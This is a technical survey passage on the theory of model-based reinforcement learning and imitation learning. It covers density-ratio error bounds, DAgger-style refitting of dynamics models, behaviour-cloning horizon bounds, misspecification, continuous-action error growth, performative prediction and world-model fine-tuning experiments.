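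Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, set out the derivation by splitting the gap in real cost into three parts. One part is the gap between the two policies' costs inside the model, which a good planner keeps small. The other two are the model's mistakes about the cost of the learned policy and about the cost of the comparison policy. Each mistake depends on the model's errors in the states that the policy in question really visits. Training measures errors only on the exploration distribution, so a density ratio has to convert one average into the other:

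cost of learned policy ≤ cost of comparison policy + planning error + ½ (c_learned + c_comparison) × H × model error.

- The planning error is how much cheaper the comparison policy is than the learned one according to the model. It is at most zero if the planner finds the model's best policy.
- The model error is the L₁ distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, averaged over the exploration distribution. If both the system and the model are deterministic, it is twice the rate of wrong predictions.
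- H equals γR/(1 − γ)², where R is the range of costs per step. It converts errors about the next state into errors about the total cost and grows with the square of the effective horizon.
- c_comparison and c_learned are the two policies' maximum density ratios relative to the exploration distribution.

If the pre-training data in the earlier example (98% common inputs and 2% rare) come from an expert whose policy is also the comparison policy, then c_comparison is 1. The planner's learned policy meets rare inputs half the time, so c_learned is 25. The model predicts the wrong next state for 1.09% of its training data, so the model error is 0.0218. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 90, and the last term of the bound is 13 × 90 × 0.0218, or about 25.5. No policy can have a total cost above 10, so the bound is useless. If the learned policy visited the same states as the expert,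 the term would be about 2.

Ross and Bagnell construct cases in which the bound holds with equality, so a better proof could not tighten it in general. More data removes the sampling error, but the error of the best model in the class remains, and the density ratios still multiply it.

### Why the learned policy's density ratio can be unbounded

No method is guaranteed to match a policy that spends most of its time where nobody has collected data, so some dependence on c_comparison is unavoidable. Engineers can keep c_comparison small by exploring where good policies go, but they can't control c_learned this way because the planner produces the learned policy only after training. A guarantee made before training must therefore cover every policy the planner might produce. If one of them enters states that the exploration distribution never includes, the ratio is infinite. Ross and Bagnell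 note that when the data come from running some base policy, the learned policy can be arbitrarily worse than that policy.

A planner that searches for the lowest predicted cost favours states whose cost the model underestimates. The model's errors in unfamiliar states therefore matter more than they might if the planner entered those states by accident. Overestimates do less harm, because the planner avoids those states and at worst misses a good option.

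*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model is almost always exploitable, meaning that some policy performs better than another in the model but worse in reality. If the available policies include every small variation of at least one randomised policy, then every model of a finite system is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or the policies are all equally good in the model or in reality. Restricting the set to near-optimal policies doesn't prevent this. The proof compares how real and predicted performance change as the policy changes slightly. Unless the two always improve in exactly the same direction, some small change improves one and worsens the other.

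The misranked pairs may differ by a trivial amount, so the paper also derives a safe horizon. Suppose the predicted distribution of the next state is never off by more than 0.5% in total variation (half the L₁ distance), and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Up to an effective horizon of about 10.8 steps, a policy that is better than another by more than 0.5 in the model cannot be worse by more than 0.5 in reality. The same guarantee over 100 steps requires an error about a hundred times smaller. The error must be that small in every state, which pre-training on an expert's trajectories cannot ensure.

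The defensive choice for batch training is to explore uniformly, which caps both density ratios at the number of state–action pairs. That number can be enormous, since dividing each of 21 state variables into only ten levels gives 10²¹ states. Uniform exploration also tends to require a simulator that can start from any state. Another defence is to keep the planner close to the data, as *Skill-JEPA* does, although its bound covers only one prediction step, not a whole run.

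### Half exploration data, half on-policy data

Ross and Bagnell's iterative algorithm extends DAgger from policies to dynamics models. It starts with a model and a policy planned in that model. In each round, half of the new transitions come from the exploration distribution and half from running the current policy in the real system. The algorithm adds them to all the earlier data, refits the model and plans a new policy. To sample from the current policy, it starts a run, stops with probability 1 − γ at each step and keeps only the last transition, so each time step is sampled in proportion to its discount weight.

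This removes c_learned from the bound. Let e_learned be the model's error on the states and actions of the current policy, and e_explore its error on the exploration distribution. The comparison policy's error is at most c_comparison × e_explore, as before, but training now measures e_learned directly. Since c_comparison cannot be below 1,

½ H (e_learned + c_comparison × e_explore) ≤ c_comparison × H × ½ (e_learned + e_explore).

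The last factor is the average error on that round's half-and-half data.

In the worked example, the mixture contains 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 50% = 26% rare inputs. The density ratio of the rare inputs falls from 25 to 0.5/0.26, or about 1.9. The ratio could not exceed 2 for any policy, because half of the data come from that policy.

The old model's error is 1.1% on the original data and 8.2% on the mixture, and the model has to be refitted to reduce the latter. Suppose the refitted model errs on 2% of common inputs and 5% of rare ones, as in the earlier example of fine-tuning. Its error on the mixture is then about 2.8%, and the last term of the bound is 1 × 90 × 0.056, or about 5. The training error has more than doubled since pre-training, but the bound on the extra cost has fallen from 25.5 to about 5.

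This calculation assumes that the new policy still meets rare inputs half the time. In fact each refit can send the planner somewhere new. DAgger's no-regret argument covers this too, with models in place of policies, and for the best policy of the sequence it gives

cost of best policy ≤ cost of comparison policy + average planning error + c_comparison × H × (error of the best model on the aggregate data + average regret).

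The regret typically falls in proportion to 1/√N over N rounds. Nobody can compute the L₁ distance from samples, because each sample shows only one next state, not the whole distribution. Ross and Bagnell therefore also state the bound for maximum-likelihood training, using the fact that the L₁ error is at most √(2 × KL), where KL is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because of the square root, halving this version of the error term requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

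### Either a good policy or a poor fit

Under Ross and Bagnell's guarantee, either the algorithm finds a good policy or no model in the class has a low error on the aggregate data. In the second case, the engineer needs a better model class. With batch training, a bad policy doesn't show that the model class is inadequate, because a model can have a low training error and still lead to a bad policy.

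The dichotomy assumes an exploration distribution that covers a good policy. It also leaves many intermediate cases unresolved, because what counts as "low" error depends on the horizon. With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 9,900. Even an L₁ error of 0.001 then allows an extra cost of about 10, where the maximum total cost is 100.

A model that fits poorly can still lead to a good plan. Vemula and colleagues describe a branching task in which only the first decision matters much. Of the two available models, one is accurate only for that decision and the other is accurate everywhere else. Fitting by prediction error favours the second model, although only the first leads to a good plan. When they tested the 2012 algorithm on a small version of this task, it settled on the second model. Their alternative measures each prediction error by how much it changes the predicted future cost,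 and it chose the first model more often. But it has to evaluate the policy inside the learned model, which they say is difficult in large problems.

The planner must also be nearly optimal. In *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning*, Talvitie (2015) showed that Ross and Bagnell's algorithm may perform poorly when the planner is not. In *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie (2016) ran experiments on a simple video game in which a spaceship shoots at three targets. For each possible action, the planner simulates 50 random continuations of 15 steps, then takes the action with the best average result. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm did poorly even when the model class contained a perfect model.

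This happens because the model has to predict what happens under random continuations to rank actions correctly, but neither the expert nor the current policy plays randomly. The planner therefore queries the model about states missing from both halves of the data. A variant that also collects random continuations in the real game performed well with the same planner.

That variant also failed once the bullseyes on the targets began to move. The model's only input was the current screen, which does not show which way a bullseye is moving. The model predicted a slightly wrong screen, then made further errors when that screen became its next input. Within a few steps, the targets tended to disappear. Yet this model had the lowest one-step error possible in its class. Real transitions, whichever policy collects them, do not include the impossible screens that the model produces.

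### Expert data only in the first round

The idea of refitting a model on the learned policy's failures is older. In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) wanted to avoid algorithms that deliberately seek out poorly modelled states. Their project's first helicopter crash happened during manual exploration, when a pilot moved the controls through their extreme ranges and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. Their method fits a model to a teacher's demonstrations, then runs the policy that performs best in that model. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the method stops. Otherwise it adds the failed flights to the data and repeats, so all the data added after the demonstrations are on-policy.

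They prove that this reaches nearly the teacher's performance in a number of rounds that is polynomial in the size of the problem. The planner could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the policy it chose must look at least about as good in the model. If the chosen policy does clearly worse in reality, and the model is right about the teacher, then the model must be wrong about the chosen policy. That policy must therefore have visited states that the model predicts poorly, and the data from those visits help correct the model. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate wherever it needs to be.

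The proof requires the model to stay accurate for the teacher's policy as other data accumulate. To guarantee this, Abbeel and Ng assume that the true system belongs to the model class. In a finite system, the model has separate parameters for each state and action, so data from one state-action pair cannot worsen the predictions for another. In their linear systems, wrong parameters are very unlikely to fit later data much better than the true ones, wherever those data come from. Under these assumptions, on-policy data are enough if the initial data are good. Ross and Bagnell removed the need for the true system to be in the model class.

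### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the three approaches on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, which has a 21-dimensional state and four controls. In one task, the helicopter had to hover in strong noise, with either no control delay or a delay of one step. In the other, the "nose-in funnel", it had to fly four circles with its nose pointing at the centre. The models were linear, with separate parameters for each time step in the funnel. They could not represent the delay, because the current state does not include the previous command.

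For hovering, every method collected 100 transitions per round, over 50 rounds without delay and 100 with delay. For the funnel, every method collected 500 transitions per round over 100 rounds. Ross and Bagnell repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. They tried three exploration distributions for batch training and DAgger: the desired trajectory with small random disturbances, an expert controller's flights, and the same controller's flights with noise added to its commands.

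DAgger beat batch training in all three settings, whichever exploration distribution they both used, and it always performed well eventually. In each hovering task, batch training did well with only one of the three distributions, so an engineer using it would have had to guess the right one beforehand.

In the hovering tasks, DAgger also ended up outperforming the expert. The expert controller came from a linear approximation of the true dynamics around the hovering state, but noise and delay often pushed the helicopter far from that state. DAgger fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter reached. For a limited model class, the approximation that is exact at the hovering state was not the most useful for control.

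Abbeel and Ng's method improved on its initial policy and then levelled off in both tasks. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of expert data after the first round. After 50 rounds of equal size, the first round makes up 2% of the data, and a misspecified model can have a lower total error if it is less accurate on that round.

Suppose a command moves the helicopter by 1 unit in the states on the expert's path and by 2 units where the current policy flies, and the model must use one number for both. With 2% expert data and 98% from the current policy, least squares gives 1.98, which is almost exactly right for the current policy but almost twice the true value on the expert's path. The planner then misjudges the expert's manoeuvre and may never try it, in which case no new data arrive to correct the mistake. With equal shares, the estimate is 1.5, which is off by 0.5 in both places,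 so the planner can at least compare the two options with errors of the same size.

The bound worsens in the same way. If a share α of each round's data comes from the exploration distribution, the derivation above gives a multiplier of ½ × max[1/(1 − α), c_comparison/α] in place of c_comparison. When the exploration data match the comparison policy, the multiplier is 1 at α = 50% and 25 at α = 2%, and it grows without limit as α approaches zero. On-policy data alone can show where the model is wrong about the current policy, but not whether a better policy exists elsewhere.

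The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of balance. Over 50 rounds of hovering, DAgger with the expert's flights received about 2,500 expert transitions, while Abbeel and Ng's method received about 100. Giving the original 100 transitions half of the total weight would have separated the benefit of balance from the benefit of more expert data.

Vemula and colleagues later found that exploration data also helped MBPO, which uses neural-network models, learn simulated locomotion from fewer real interactions. They also reran the helicopter task, giving their method and the 2012 algorithm the same exploration data. Their method made one planning pass along the desired trajectory in each new model, instead of planning to convergence. It learned a better policy than the 2012 algorithm from the same amount of real data, with far fewer calls to the solver. However, it depends more on the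 exploration distribution, which determines where the planner improves the policy as well as half of the model's training data. That distribution need not require new expert flights in every round. *Hybrid RL* (2022) combines a fixed recorded dataset with on-policy data, and notes that such a dataset is much easier to obtain than the ability to restart a system in well-chosen states.

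## Theory: when training on the learner's own inputs is unnecessary, insufficient or unstable

The T²ε bound, which makes behaviour cloning look far worse than DAgger on long tasks, assumes a given error rate ε. A fairer comparison gives each method the same number of expert trajectories and measures how much reward the resulting policy loses.

### Behaviour cloning without a horizon penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, made this comparison. They assume that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and some number R, and that the learner chooses from a class of |Π| policies that includes the expert (the realisable case). Training minimises the *log loss*, which adds up log(1/p) over all recorded steps, where p is the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. Language models train on the same loss. If the expert is deterministic, then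 after n trajectories, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expert's expected reward − learner's expected reward ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The horizon T does not appear in the bound. With 1,000 policies, 1,000 trajectories and δ = 5%, the learner loses at most about 8.5% of R. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T, whereas earlier analyses of behaviour cloning gave a bound that grows as T².

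The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. A learner loses reward only in runs where it disagrees with the expert at least once, and it loses at most R in each. The expert and the learner see the same states until they first disagree, so the probability of a disagreement is the same whichever is in control, despite any later shift in states.

The remaining step is to show that training makes a disagreement unlikely. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising the log loss selects the policy that makes the whole recorded runs most likely. Standard results on maximum likelihood then bound the squared *Hellinger distance*, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the learner's runs and the expert's by 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.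 The probability of a disagreement is at most four times this squared distance.

This does not contradict the T²ε bound. The older argument multiplies two worst cases that cannot occur together. One is that a policy trained on n trajectories may still be wrong on up to about ln|Π|/n of steps, however long the trajectories are. This happens when mistakes cluster in a few runs. If one run in a hundred takes place entirely in fog, a policy that fails only in fog is wrong on 1% of steps but spoils just 1% of runs.

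The other worst case requires isolated mistakes spread over many runs. If a policy disagrees with the expert on a random 1% of steps, 63% of the expert's 100-step runs contain a disagreement. The chance that it matches the expert on every step of ten demonstrations is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so training soon rules it out. Isolated mistakes do more harm when runs are longer, but it also takes fewer demonstrations to detect them.

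The result depends on using the same policy, or at least shared parameters, at every step. If each step has a separate policy, ln|Π| grows in proportion to T and the bound is again quadratic in T. DAgger then has the better guarantee, because its bound replaces R with u, the most reward that one wrong action can lose when the expert takes over afterwards. But Foster and colleagues point out that almost all practical imitation work shares parameters across steps. For such classes, they prove that no interactive algorithm can improve on behaviour cloning in general. Their example has only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and a mistake loses only one step's reward. Even so, every algorithm can lose an amount proportional to T/n.

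Randomised experts are harder to copy. The loss shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the number of trajectories needed can grow as T², where T is the number of steps in each trajectory, whether or not the learner can interact with the expert. The number grows only linearly in T if no single action changes the expert's expected total reward by more than a constant.

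Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to copy experts with the same architecture, which made the problem realisable. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1. Longer horizons did not noticeably increase the loss in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game Beamrider, but the loss grew with sequence length in a task of closing brackets in the right order. The expert network's weights also grew in that task, which suggests that longer sequences required a more complex policy. The horizon can therefore still matter through |Π|, even though it does not appear in the formula.

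### What interaction can still add

Foster and colleagues describe three other ways in which interaction can help, each with a deliberately artificial example. One is that it can spare the learner from copying complicated behaviour. In their example, a two-step task, the expert chooses its first action by a complicated random rule, and a simple second action corrects any bad first choice. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated rule, but DAgger can learn the correction from a few episodes.

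Feedback on the value of each action, as in AggreVaTe, can help where the expert's actions alone do not, because learning which actions are good can be much easier than reproducing a complicated expert. In one example, adding these values to recorded expert trajectories does not help, and the learner has to receive them at the states it reaches itself.

Interaction also allows deliberate exploration. Suppose one state would reveal which of two policies the expert follows, but the expert never goes there. Recorded data cannot include that state, and DAgger doesn't look for it either. An algorithm that goes there on purpose can identify the expert's policy almost immediately.

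### When no available policy matches the expert

Realisability, a strong assumption, is one of the criteria Spencer and colleagues use to separate three regimes of imitation learning. In the *easy* regime, the policy class contains the expert, so the error goes to zero with enough demonstrations and behaviour cloning suffices. In the *Goldilocks* regime, the class does not contain the expert, but the density ratio between the learner's states and the expert's is at most a constant C. An error rate of ε on the expert's states then becomes at most Cε on the learner's, and the earlier uTε bound gives an extra cost of at most uTCε.

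Their method for the Goldilocks regime, ALICE, runs the learner in a simulator to see which states it visits, then reweights the recorded demonstrations to match. This method needs on-policy states but no new labels. In the *hard* regime, the learner reaches states that the demonstrations don't cover, so reweighting cannot help and an expert has to label those states. Spencer and colleagues found that popular simulated benchmarks belong to the easy regime and that plain behaviour cloning did very well on them. Good results on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle the other two regimes.

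Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, worked out how the horizon matters once realisability fails. They look for a guarantee of the form

D²(learner, expert) ≤ A × D²(best model in the class, expert) + a term that vanishes with more data,

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole sequences. The approximation factor A measures how much worse the learner may be than the best available model. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss of reward grows with the square root of A, so a factor of 100 in A allows about ten times the loss.

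With the ordinary log loss, A can be infinite. Suppose one model copies the expert perfectly, except that it gives probability zero to a sentence the expert writes one time in a million. A second model is mediocre everywhere but gives every sentence some probability. Once the rare sentence appears in the data, the first model's loss is infinite and training selects the second.

If the expert's probability for a token is never more than W times the model's, A is finite and grows roughly as T log W. This growth does occur in some cases, where the best model is at a squared distance of d² from the expert but training returns one at a distance proportional to d²T, even with unlimited data. Rohatgi and colleagues reduce the other sources of error by comparing several separately trained models on held-out data and by mixing the expert's probabilities into the loss when they are available, but neither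 change removes the factor of T.

No method that adds up a separate loss for each token can remove it. The proof covers any algorithm that fits a policy one step at a time, using the expert's behaviour up to that step and the policies already fitted. This includes forward training, so the limit also applies to some interactive methods. But in the example behind this proof, the best model's squared distance from the expert is only 2⁻ᵀ, so at T = 100 even a hundred times that value is negligible. The example for the ordinary log loss is more worrying because its errors need not be so small.

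The recorded data contain enough information to avoid the problem, because an existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, makes A a constant. It compares each model with every rival by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to a complete sequence, and limits the influence of any one sequence so that a rare one cannot decide the outcome. But the required optimisation is impractical for large model classes.

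Rohatgi and colleagues also show that a fast substitute is unlikely to exist. They study models in which linear combinations of fixed text features determine the next token's probabilities. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can make A constant for all such models, or even let it grow a little more slowly than every power of T. The result does not rule out a factor such as √T. For sequences of two symbols, they give an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens at a time and reduces A to about T/K, but its running time rises steeply with K. The hardness result does not apply when the learner can read the expert's probabilities, as a student model often can in distillation. The paper left open whether other kinds of interactive algorithm could improve on the factor of T.

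*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies interaction more directly. Its examples of misspecification include a self-driving car that cannot recognise a traffic officer's hand gestures and a humanoid robot whose body cannot reproduce a person's movements. The paper first shows that a good policy is statistically achievable. A learner that knows the system's dynamics can hold a tournament between all pairs of policies and choose one whose states and actions resemble the expert's. The loss is at most three times the effective horizon times the distance between the expert and the closest available policy, plus sampling error. Such a tournament is impossible for a class as large as the set of neural networks.

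Without further assumptions, interaction does not make the problem tractable. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use an earlier lower bound for problems with up to 2ᵀ candidate policies. Finding a policy within 1/4 of optimal requires a number of expert or simulator queries proportional to the number of policies. For T = 30, that can mean about a billion queries. The bound holds even when the expert reports the exact value of any action in any state and the simulator can start from any state.

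DAgger's guarantee is consistent with this lower bound because it is useful only when ε_N, the lowest error on the aggregate data, is small. A class can contain a good policy that rarely agrees with the expert, as in the example of the road with cliffs, and ε_N can then be large.

To make the problem tractable, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues assume that the policy class is flexible enough to improve a policy in the states the expert visits. For a given policy and reward function, they take the improvement available from the best action in each state and subtract the improvement that the best policy in the class achieves. The *policy completeness error* is the largest average gap over all the policies and rewards considered. This error can be small even if the class does not contain the expert.

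Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between two steps. It looks for a reward function that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and then it improves the learner under that reward, starting simulated runs from states in the demonstrations. The learner's loss is at most

T × completeness error + T² × policy optimisation error + T√(ln|𝓡|/m),

where |𝓡| is the number of possible reward functions and m is the number of rounds. More simulation reduces the last two terms but not the first. Each step earns at most 1, so no policy can lose more than T, and the bound is informative only if the completeness error is well below 1. At T = 100, a completeness error of 0.05 allows a loss of 5.

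The learner may be unable to reach the expert's states. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to dunk a basketball when a simulation starts it near the rim, but this is useless if it cannot jump that high, and it would do better to learn a layup. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend adding starting states from weaker behaviour that the learner can reproduce. The benefit depends on the maximum density ratio between the states of the best achievable policy and these extra data. In simulated locomotion and control tasks, extra data with better coverage improved the learned policy. When the learner cannot avoid every mistake, interacting with the environment helps it find out which mistakes harm performance most, and this does not necessarily require an expert it can query.

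### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' horizon-free bound also requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly in most runs, which is generally impossible when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* considers a learner that sees n exact samples of a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. The learner can get within about 1/n of the function, but in the worst case it is exactly right with probability zero. Similarly, a steering policy can be very accurate and still differ from the expert in every run, in which case the bound guarantees nothing useful.

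The paper's examples of exponential growth arise even under favourable conditions. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The effects of a disturbance die out exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The learner does not know the dynamics, and it must return a smooth policy that depends only on the current state, possibly with added noise that does not depend on the state. In the worst case, its error in use is then at least

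constant × 1.05ᵀ × (best achievable error on the expert's data), up to a ceiling.

When T is 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130. If the error on the expert's data falls as 1/n, the number of demonstrations required doubles with every 14 additional steps. The result applies to every method that learns only from recorded expert data, including offline reinforcement learning.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's data but need opposite corrections elsewhere. In a simplified version, an error x becomes 1.1x at the next step in the first system and −1.1x in the second, and the learner's policy adds a correction kx. The error grows by 10% per step in both systems if k = 0, faster in the first if k is positive, and faster in the second if k is negative. The expert never makes the error, so the learner cannot tell from the expert's data which system it is in. In the full construction,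 both systems would be stable if the learner did nothing, but a smooth policy that copies the expert where there are data cannot also do nothing nearby. When the researchers simulated this system, the learned policy performed worse as training went on, even though its validation loss fell, and random actions did better than any learned policy.

This is a worst case, and the walking task of Foster and colleagues, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. The worst case is more severe if the system is unstable without control. The error can then double at every step, whatever kind of policy the learner returns, provided the system has enough state variables. However, when the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, for example because of random disturbances, ordinary behaviour cloning of a stabilising expert avoids exponential growth, and its error bound has a factor only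 linear in T.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* analyses two ways to avoid exponential error growth without running the learner during training. One of them, *action chunking*, is enough if the system is stable without control. The policy predicts several actions at once, and the robot executes them without checking the state in between. Errors shrink during each chunk, and wrong corrections have less chance to feed back. For long enough chunks, the squared error over a run is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. This assumes that the policy would be stable in the dynamics it implicitly predicts, though these need not match the true dynamics. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants. Predicting a long sequence but replanning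 after every step does not give the same guarantee.

If the system is unstable without control, the expert has to provide different data. The analysis adds random noise to the expert's actions as the system executes them but records the actions the expert intended. The learner then trains on an equal mixture of noisy and undisturbed runs. If the expert keeps the system stable and the expert, the dynamics and the learned policy are all smooth, the squared error over a run is at most proportional to

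(T/σ²) × (squared error on the mixed data),

where σ is the size of the noise. The noise must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth the system and the policies are.

Fixed noise works because it enters the system through the actions, as the learner's mistakes do. The system amplifies both in the same directions, so the directions in which errors grow fastest receive the most training data. The undisturbed runs are necessary because noise in a nonlinear system can shift the average path. With noisy runs alone, an error proportional to σ⁴ can remain no matter how many runs the expert provides.

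The simulations support the distinction between stable and unstable systems. On a difficult tool-hanging task, where a low-level controller kept the robot stable, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. On a simulated running cheetah without such a controller, chunking performed very badly. Noise injection on the cheetah did about as well as DAgger and DART, a method that adjusts the noise to the learner's errors. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART could both do worse than fixed noise, in DAgger's case because poor policies produced poor training runs.

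In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, Park and Lee (2026) avoid collecting even the noisy expert runs. They alter the robot's recorded joint positions and train the policy to rejoin the demonstrated path, supervising only the later part of its predicted action sequence. This raised the average success rate across 51 simulated manipulation tasks. Their theory covers only small disturbances and does not guarantee that the robot recovers.

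### Repeated retraining

When the learner's own data are useful, collecting them once may not be enough, because the retrained model can change the data again. Perdomo and colleagues analysed the simplest version of this loop in *Performative Prediction*. In each round, they deploy a model, collect the resulting data and fit a new model to those data alone. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data produced by its deployment returns the same model.

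Whether the loop settles depends on three quantities. The sensitivity e limits how strongly the data respond to the model: changing the model's parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most ed, measured by how far the data points have to move on average. The constant α is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data. If

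e < α/β,

there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most eβ/α. Above this threshold, the loop can fail to settle.

Suppose the model is a single estimate, and the average outcome is 1 plus e times the estimate in use. This could be a price forecast that pulls the real price towards it. With squared error, α and β are equal, so the threshold is e = 1. The new estimate is the average outcome:

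new estimate = 1 + e × old estimate.

For e = 0.5, starting from 0, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. They converge to 2, and the remaining gap halves each round. For e = 1.2, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and about 5.4, and after 20 rounds the estimate is about 187. An estimate of exactly −5 would stay there, but each round multiplies any other estimate's distance from −5 by 1.2.

Keeping all earlier data, as DAgger does, can stop the estimate from overshooting, but it only slows the estimate's growth when outcomes reinforce the forecast too strongly. For e = −1.2, where outcomes move against the forecast, retraining on the latest data gives 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, with ever wider swings. If each new estimate is instead the average of all outcomes so far, the estimates are 1, 0.4, 0.44 and 0.448, and they settle at about 0.455. For e = 1.2, the averaged estimate reaches only about 5 after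 20 rounds, but it still grows without limit.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. Suppose e is still 0.5, but outcomes vary more when the estimate is larger. Each outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the average, by 0.4 times the estimate. The sensitivity is still 0.5 and retraining still settles at 2, where the mean squared error is 0.64. An estimate of about 1.22 would have an error of 0.39, because it would cause less variable outcomes. Retraining does not find this estimate because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

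In the price example, the model changes the correct answer. If the controller changes only the inputs, retraining gives the same correct model whatever the controller does, provided the model class contains the truth and the data are sufficient. With a misspecified model, repeated retraining can fail to settle even when the correct answers stay fixed. For example, the helicopter model must use one number for a command's effect, but the true value is 1 unit in region A and 2 units in region B. Suppose the planner goes to B if the model's number is below 1.5 and to A otherwise. If the model is retrained on the latest data alone, its estimate alternates indefinitely between 1 and 2. If the engineer keeps equal amounts of data from every round, the estimate approaches 1.5, but the planner still switches regions each time. Perdomo and colleagues' condition cannot hold here, because a tiny change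 in the estimate can send the planner to a different region.

DAgger's no-regret guarantee does not require the cycle of training and data collection to converge. But if the data distribution keeps changing, even the best single policy on all the collected data may perform badly.

### Conditions and guarantees

In the table, n is the number of expert trajectories. The bounds leave out constant factors and most logarithmic terms.

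| What is assumed | What the theory guarantees | Is on-policy data needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Class contains a deterministic expert; steps share parameters; log loss; total reward at most R | Loss of at most R ln\|Π\|/n, with no separate dependence on T | No |
| Same, but each step has a separate policy | R ln\|Π\|/n for behaviour cloning and u ln\|Π\|/n for DAgger, where ln\|Π\| grows with T | Helps if mistakes are cheap to correct |
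| Class does not contain the expert; training adds up per-token losses | Squared distance from the expert can be about T times that of the best model | Not enough by itself: forward training has the same limit |
| Class does not contain the expert; density ratio at most C | Extra cost of at most uTCε | The bound holds without it; reweighting uses the learner's states but no new labels |
| Class does not contain the expert; learner reaches states outside the demonstrations | Extra cost of about uTε_N with DAgger | Yes, with expert labels; useful only if some policy fits the aggregate data |
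| Class does not contain the expert; low policy completeness error | Loss of at most T times that error, plus terms that more simulation reduces | Yes, but without new expert labels |
| Continuous actions; system stable without control; long enough action chunks | Squared error in use at most a constant times the error on expert data | No |
| Continuous actions; system unstable without control; smooth dynamics and policies; noise added to some expert runs | Squared error in use at most T/σ² times the error on the mixed data | No, but the expert must provide new runs |
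| Repeated retraining on the latest data; sensitivity below α/β | Convergence to one stable model, which may not be the best | Yes, in every round |

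## Experiments on world models fine-tuned on the planner's trajectories

Ross and Bagnell's helicopter experiments supported refitting a dynamics model partly on the current policy's data, but their models were linear and had only 21 state variables. Newer experiments with large neural networks that predict future camera observations have had less consistent results. Fine-tuning on the planner's own trajectories helped in one of three tasks. One explanation for the failures is that such models mainly lack data. A competing explanation is that they mainly produce an optimization landscape that is hard for the planner to search.

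### How planners use a world model

Most of the world models below have two parts. An encoder compresses a camera image into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z. A transition model f then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. To judge a plan of H actions, the planner applies f once per action and measures how far the predicted end state lies from the encoded goal:

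predicted loss = ‖ẑ_(H+1) − z_goal‖², where ẑ_(t+1) = f(ẑ_t, a_t).

*Gradient-based planning* starts from a rough sequence of actions, often a random one. It computes how a small change in each action would change the predicted loss, adjusts all the actions to lower it, and repeats this hundreds of times. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) needs no derivatives. It draws many action sequences from a normal distribution, keeps those with the lowest predicted loss, fits a new normal distribution to them and draws again. After several rounds, it returns the mean of the last distribution. Both methods can plan once and execute the whole plan, or execute part of it, observe the result and plan again. The second approach is called *model predictive control* (MPC).

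The *model–simulator gap* is the loss a plan gets in the simulator minus the loss the model predicted for it. Agrawal and colleagues saw it widen with gradient-based planning but not with CEM. The gap only detects failures in which the model mispredicts a plan's loss. For example, if the model predicts a loss of 0.02 and the simulator gives 0.30, the gap is 0.28. If both losses are 0.30, the gap is zero, even though the search failed to find a good plan.

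### On-policy and adversarial fine-tuning

Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned DINO-WM, an existing world model, and left its image encoder frozen, so only the transition model changed. They used three simulated tasks, each with a goal 25 steps away. In PushT, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In PointMaze, it applies forces to a ball in a maze, and in Wall, it must get from one room to another through a door. The PushT recordings came from a noisy expert, and the PointMaze recordings from random behaviour.

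Their on-policy method, Online World Modeling, lets the gradient-based planner produce a plan and then executes it in the simulator. The model trains on the states that really followed, so every label is correct. Their other method, Adversarial World Modeling, works from the existing recordings and needs no simulator. It shifts each recorded state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error,

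δ = ε × sign(gradient of the prediction error with respect to the input),

where ε sets the size of the shift. The model then learns to predict the original next state from the shifted input, which discourages it from reacting strongly to tiny changes.

With MPC and the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each variable, the original model succeeded in 76% of PushT trials, 80% of Wall trials and 68% of PointMaze trials. On-policy fine-tuning raised PointMaze to 88% but did not change the PushT or Wall results. Adversarial fine-tuning reached 92% on PushT, 96% on Wall and 98% on PointMaze. The PushT result only matched CEM with the original model, but gradient-based planning took about a tenth of the time.

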